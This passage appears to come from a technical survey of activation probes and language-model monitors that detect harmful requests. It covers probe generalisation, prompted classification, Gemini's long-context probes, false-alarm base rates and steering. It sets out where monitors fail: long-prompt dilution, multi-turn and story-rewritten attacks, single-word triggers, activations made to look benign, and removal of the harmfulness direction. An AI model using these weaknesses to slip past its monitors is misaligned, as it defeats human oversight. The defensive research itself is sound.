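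A classifier could identify a prompt's source from Llama's activations 89.1% of the time. Fomin tried to improve accuracy on missing sources by removing the 16 directions that best identified the source, but accuracy fell by 1.75 points on average. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Detection improved by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and fell by 34.4 points on another set of injections. Information about source and harm therefore seems to overlap, so removing one also removes some of the other. Six other attempts to close the gap changed accuracy by at most about one point.

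### Asking the model to classify the request

A probe may generalise better if the model has just processed an instruction to classify the request. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction of this kind after the user's message and read the activation at its last token. The software does this in a temporary copy of the model's computation, so the instruction doesn't affect the answer.

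They tested several versions of the text to see which part helped. One told the model to read the message carefully. Another told it to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, and a third used the labels "malicious" and "benign". The table below shows the average change in percentage points, compared with adding no text, for linear probes that read a single token. The average covers nine datasets with malicious prompts, and every test used a source missing from the training data.

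| Measure and model | Read carefully | Classify as A or B | Classify as malicious or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.4 | +3.6 | +3.8 |
| AUROC, Qwen3.5-9B | +0.8 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| AUROC, Gemma-4-12B | +0.6 | +2.7 | +3.2 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms, Llama | −9.1 | −8.4 | +19.6 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms, Qwen | +4.7 | +4.2 | +4.5 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms, Gemma | +17.3 | +17.6 | +24.2 |

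The meaningless labels improved AUROC about as much as the real ones, so the instruction to classify seems to matter more than the criterion. At a strict threshold, however, the real labels did better in Llama and Gemma. In Llama, they raised recall from about 31% to 50%, while the meaningless labels lowered it to 22%. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have missed this difference. Even the best version missed half of the malicious prompts in Llama at this threshold.

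The Gemma results are also evidence about how many harm directions there are. David and Fomin computed the difference in means separately for each source of malicious prompts. These directions were nearly perpendicular without added text, but a classification instruction raised their average cosine from 0.18 to 0.90. The instruction also helped a direction computed from the other sources separate a held-out source from benign prompts, raising the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93. The AUROC is the better evidence because a shared set of benign prompts can raise the cosine between unrelated directions.

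The same model can therefore appear to have many harm directions or almost one, depending on where a researcher reads it and what text comes before that point. Any added text, even an unrelated fact about the ocean, raised Gemma's AUROC on this test to about 0.93, so the instruction to classify may not be the cause. In Llama and Qwen, the directions already transferred well without added text, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96.

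### Flat and curved boundaries compared

If harmfulness is a region with several faces or a curved boundary, nonlinear monitors should beat linear ones on new data. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested this with a probe that adds higher powers to the usual weighted sum. For an activation z, averaged over the prompt's tokens, the score is

s(z) = w₀ + w·z + λ₁(u₁·z)² + λ₂(u₂·z)² + … + terms up to the fifth power

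The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The squared terms can express a rule with two boundaries. In the earlier example of points on a plane, no single threshold on x − y separated the classes, but (x − y)² is 25 for all the harmful requests and at most 4 for the harmless ones.

Oldfield and colleagues compared this polynomial probe with a linear probe, a probe with only pairwise products, and two kinds of neural network. They trained them all on WildGuardMix, which contains many adversarial prompts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The validation prompts are a random part of the training set, and the test prompts are a separate set.

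| Model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | Best nonlinear, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.8 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.4 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 |

The best nonlinear probe gained at most 1.5 points over the linear one on the test set, even though the last column shows the best of four nonlinear probes, chosen after the fact. The linear probes scored 10 to 12 points lower on test prompts than on validation prompts. This left more room for improvement than in tests where linear probes are almost perfect, so the small gain is evidence that a flat boundary captures most of the information these probes can detect. For particular categories of harm, though, Oldfield and colleagues report gains of up to 10% in accuracy, which the region account predicts if the region's faces correspond to different harms.

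Fomin found no overall advantage for a nonlinear probe on missing sources. In Llama, average accuracy was 81.8% for the linear probe, 80.1% for a small neural network and 76.0% for a classifier that compared distances to a malicious and a benign cluster. The neural network's AUROC was much lower than the linear probe's (0.841 against 0.912). However, this figure combines scores from a separately trained network for each missing source, so part of the difference may come from the networks' different scales.

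Extra flexibility may still be worth the added compute. The polynomial probe can compute the linear part first, then add the higher powers only for prompts where the answer is still uncertain. Used this way, it often matched the full probe's performance with only slightly more compute than a linear probe.

### What broke in Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The main problem was that probes trained on short prompts failed when an attack request was part of a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

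Many probes compute a score at every token and average the scores. Suppose that each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and every harmless token scores −1. The average is 4.5 if the prompt also contains 20 harmless tokens, but about −1 if it contains 99,980, which is almost the same as it would be without the request.

A probe can instead use the highest score anywhere in the prompt, but longer prompts then create more chances for a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would be flagged 59% of the time.

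The table compares several designs on this trade-off. An attention probe takes an average across tokens using learned weights. The last column gives the overall error across nine test sets, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
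| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

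The first two rows use linear probes trained in the same way, which differ only in how they combine the scores of different tokens. One missed almost every long attack and the other missed almost none, so the failures on long prompts came from how the scores were combined, not from the flat boundary. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the moving average used in the second row.

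Kramár and colleagues chose the probe with ten-token windows for further tests. It did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources to train. But it missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini.

In Kramár and colleagues' detailed results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a lower overall error than any probe, although the researchers write that one of their probes outperformed every language model. The main argument for probes is cost, since they are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language-model monitor. A combined system, which used the probe's answer when it was confident and sent the remaining 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although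 the error bars were wide. The researchers did not compare their designs with *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), in which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used activations from every layer.

### Adapting a probe to its setting

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. This category is broader than harmful requests because it includes ordinary questions about medicine or investments. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the researchers tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical dialogues and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

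The probes read Llama-3.3-70B's activations and had an average AUROC above 0.91 on the outside data. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probes used about a million times less compute. McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations whose stakes were unclear, which made the tests easier in that respect than ordinary traffic.

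McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 prompts by hand to test the probe's limits, and found that individual words could mislead it. For example, it flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not after they deleted "emergency". It could also miss prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from a target dataset improved the probe's results on that dataset, and with more examples the probe overtook the best prompted language model. The original synthetic data remained useful even with 256 new examples. For developers who can label some of their own traffic, doing so is probably a better use of effort than fitting a more complicated boundary.

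Of these test inputs, only the hand-written prompts were designed to defeat the probe. Activations can also be made to look benign to a monitor while the harmful behaviour persists, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes only as one layer of defence.

### When harmful requests are rare

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If a share π of requests is harmful, and the monitor catches a share R of them and flags a share F of harmless requests, the share of alarms that are correct is

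πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Even if it catches every harmful request, only 100 of its 1,099 alarms are correct, or 9%. If it catches 43% of them, as McKenzie and colleagues' probe did at this false-positive rate, only 4% of its alarms are correct.

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
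|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | 999 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 100 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 43 | 10 | 81% |

The lower rows assume that recall stays at 43%, but a stricter threshold would normally reduce it.

The first monitor in the table could be valuable as a filter that selects requests for a language model to check. It flags 1,042 of the 100,000 requests, so the language model would need to check only about 1% of the traffic. Blocking every flagged request without this second check would be a poor use of the monitor, since 96% of the blocked requests would be harmless. If the second check kept 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 39 correct and 50 false alarms would remain, so 44% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The second check can't recover the 57 harmful requests that the probe missed.

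### Protecting safety during fine-tuning

Repair can mean changing activations while a model runs, or protecting its weights while developers fine-tune it. Protecting the weights would be simple if a few directions in weight space controlled safety and nothing else. Developers could remove the part of each fine-tuning update that lay along those directions, and the model would learn the new task and still refuse harmful requests.

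This works only if the directions needed for safety and for the task are distinct. Suppose the safety direction is (1, 0). If the update for a new task is (0, 2), removing its safety part changes nothing. If the update is (2, 2), removing that part leaves (0, 2) and discards half of the update's squared length, which may include part of what the model needed to learn.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for such subspaces in both weights and activations, and concluded that safety is not confined to a linearly distinct subspace that fine-tuning could avoid. This counts against repairs that depend on a clean separation between safety and general learning.

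Removing one direction from the activations can stop a model from refusing even if many parts of its weights help to produce refusal. Those parts may also serve other tasks. A probe direction that separates harmful from harmless requests doesn't show developers which weights to protect. Benign fine-tuning can weaken refusal while a probe can still detect harmfulness at the request, so developers need to test refusal itself during fine-tuning as well as checking the probe.

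### What each account recommends

The four accounts suggest different monitors and different repairs.

| Account | Detectors | Change to a harmful state |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | One probe for all harms | Add or remove a multiple of one vector |
| Region | One limit for each face, or a detector for each category | Move the state back across the limits it breaks |
| Hierarchy | A general detector first, then category detectors | Redirect to a related safe concept |
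| Curved surface | Several boundaries along the curve | Follow the curve to a safer point |

The best token for a monitor to read varies with the type of input, and none of these shapes determines it. In Fomin's tests on Llama, moving from the end of the user's message to the template's last token raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on a set of email injections from 71% to 29%. For harmful requests, the end of the request is a sensible place to start because light fine-tuning disturbs it least. For long documents, a monitor needs to score every token. Developers can choose between positions by testing each one on data from sources not used in training.

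Any change to the model or its users can shift a probe's scores. If AUROC on fresh labelled prompts is still high but recall has fallen, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC has fallen too, the probe needs new training data or a new direction. A region needs the same check for each of its limits.

Setting a strict threshold takes many harmless prompts. With 500 prompts, a 1% false-positive rate means about five false alarms, and the estimated rate has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.1 points. Harmless prompts are easy to collect from ordinary traffic, although a few harmful ones will be mixed in.

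Separate detectors for each category can catch harms that a general probe ranks too low, but their false alarms add up. If 14 independent detectors each flag 1% of harmless requests, together they flag about 13%. To keep the total at 1%, each could flag only about 0.07%. A hierarchy avoids this accumulation because its category detectors run only on requests that the general detector has flagged, but it misses every harm that the general detector misses. A reasonable compromise is to add a separate detector only for categories where the general one fails and the extra recall justifies the false alarms.

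**Whether to shift, project or redirect.** Adding a fixed vector or ablating a direction changes harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A conditional projection changes only activations that exceed a limit. For a single limit w·h ≤ b, the smallest change is

h′ = h − max(0, w·h − b) w / ‖w‖²

With w = (3, 4) and b = 20, the earlier average for harmless requests, (1, 3), scores 15 and stays where it is. The average for harmful requests, (4, 7), scores 40 and moves to (1.6, 3.8), which scores 20. Directional ablation would have moved both averages to (−0.8, 0.6).

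Polytope steering extends this idea to several limits. Because harmful requests are rare, most of the activations that any conditional method changes will still belong to harmless requests, so the change has to do little damage when the monitor is wrong.

The effect of moving an activation to the safe side also depends on what the labels describe. If "unsafe" means that the request is harmful, the move may make the model represent the request as harmless and become more likely to comply. In a related result, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the harmfulness direction, and the model no longer classified a bomb request as harmful. If "unsafe" describes the answer the model is writing, moving the activation to the safe side is the right correction. For a harmful request, a developer would normally leave the harmfulness signal alone and strengthen refusal.

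Redirection suits systems that can offer a safe alternative, such as an image search that returns a harmless version of an unsafe scene. A request for weapon-building instructions often has no harmless version that would satisfy the user, so refusal is better. Following a curve would require a severity scale that the model uses, and no one has yet fitted one for harm.
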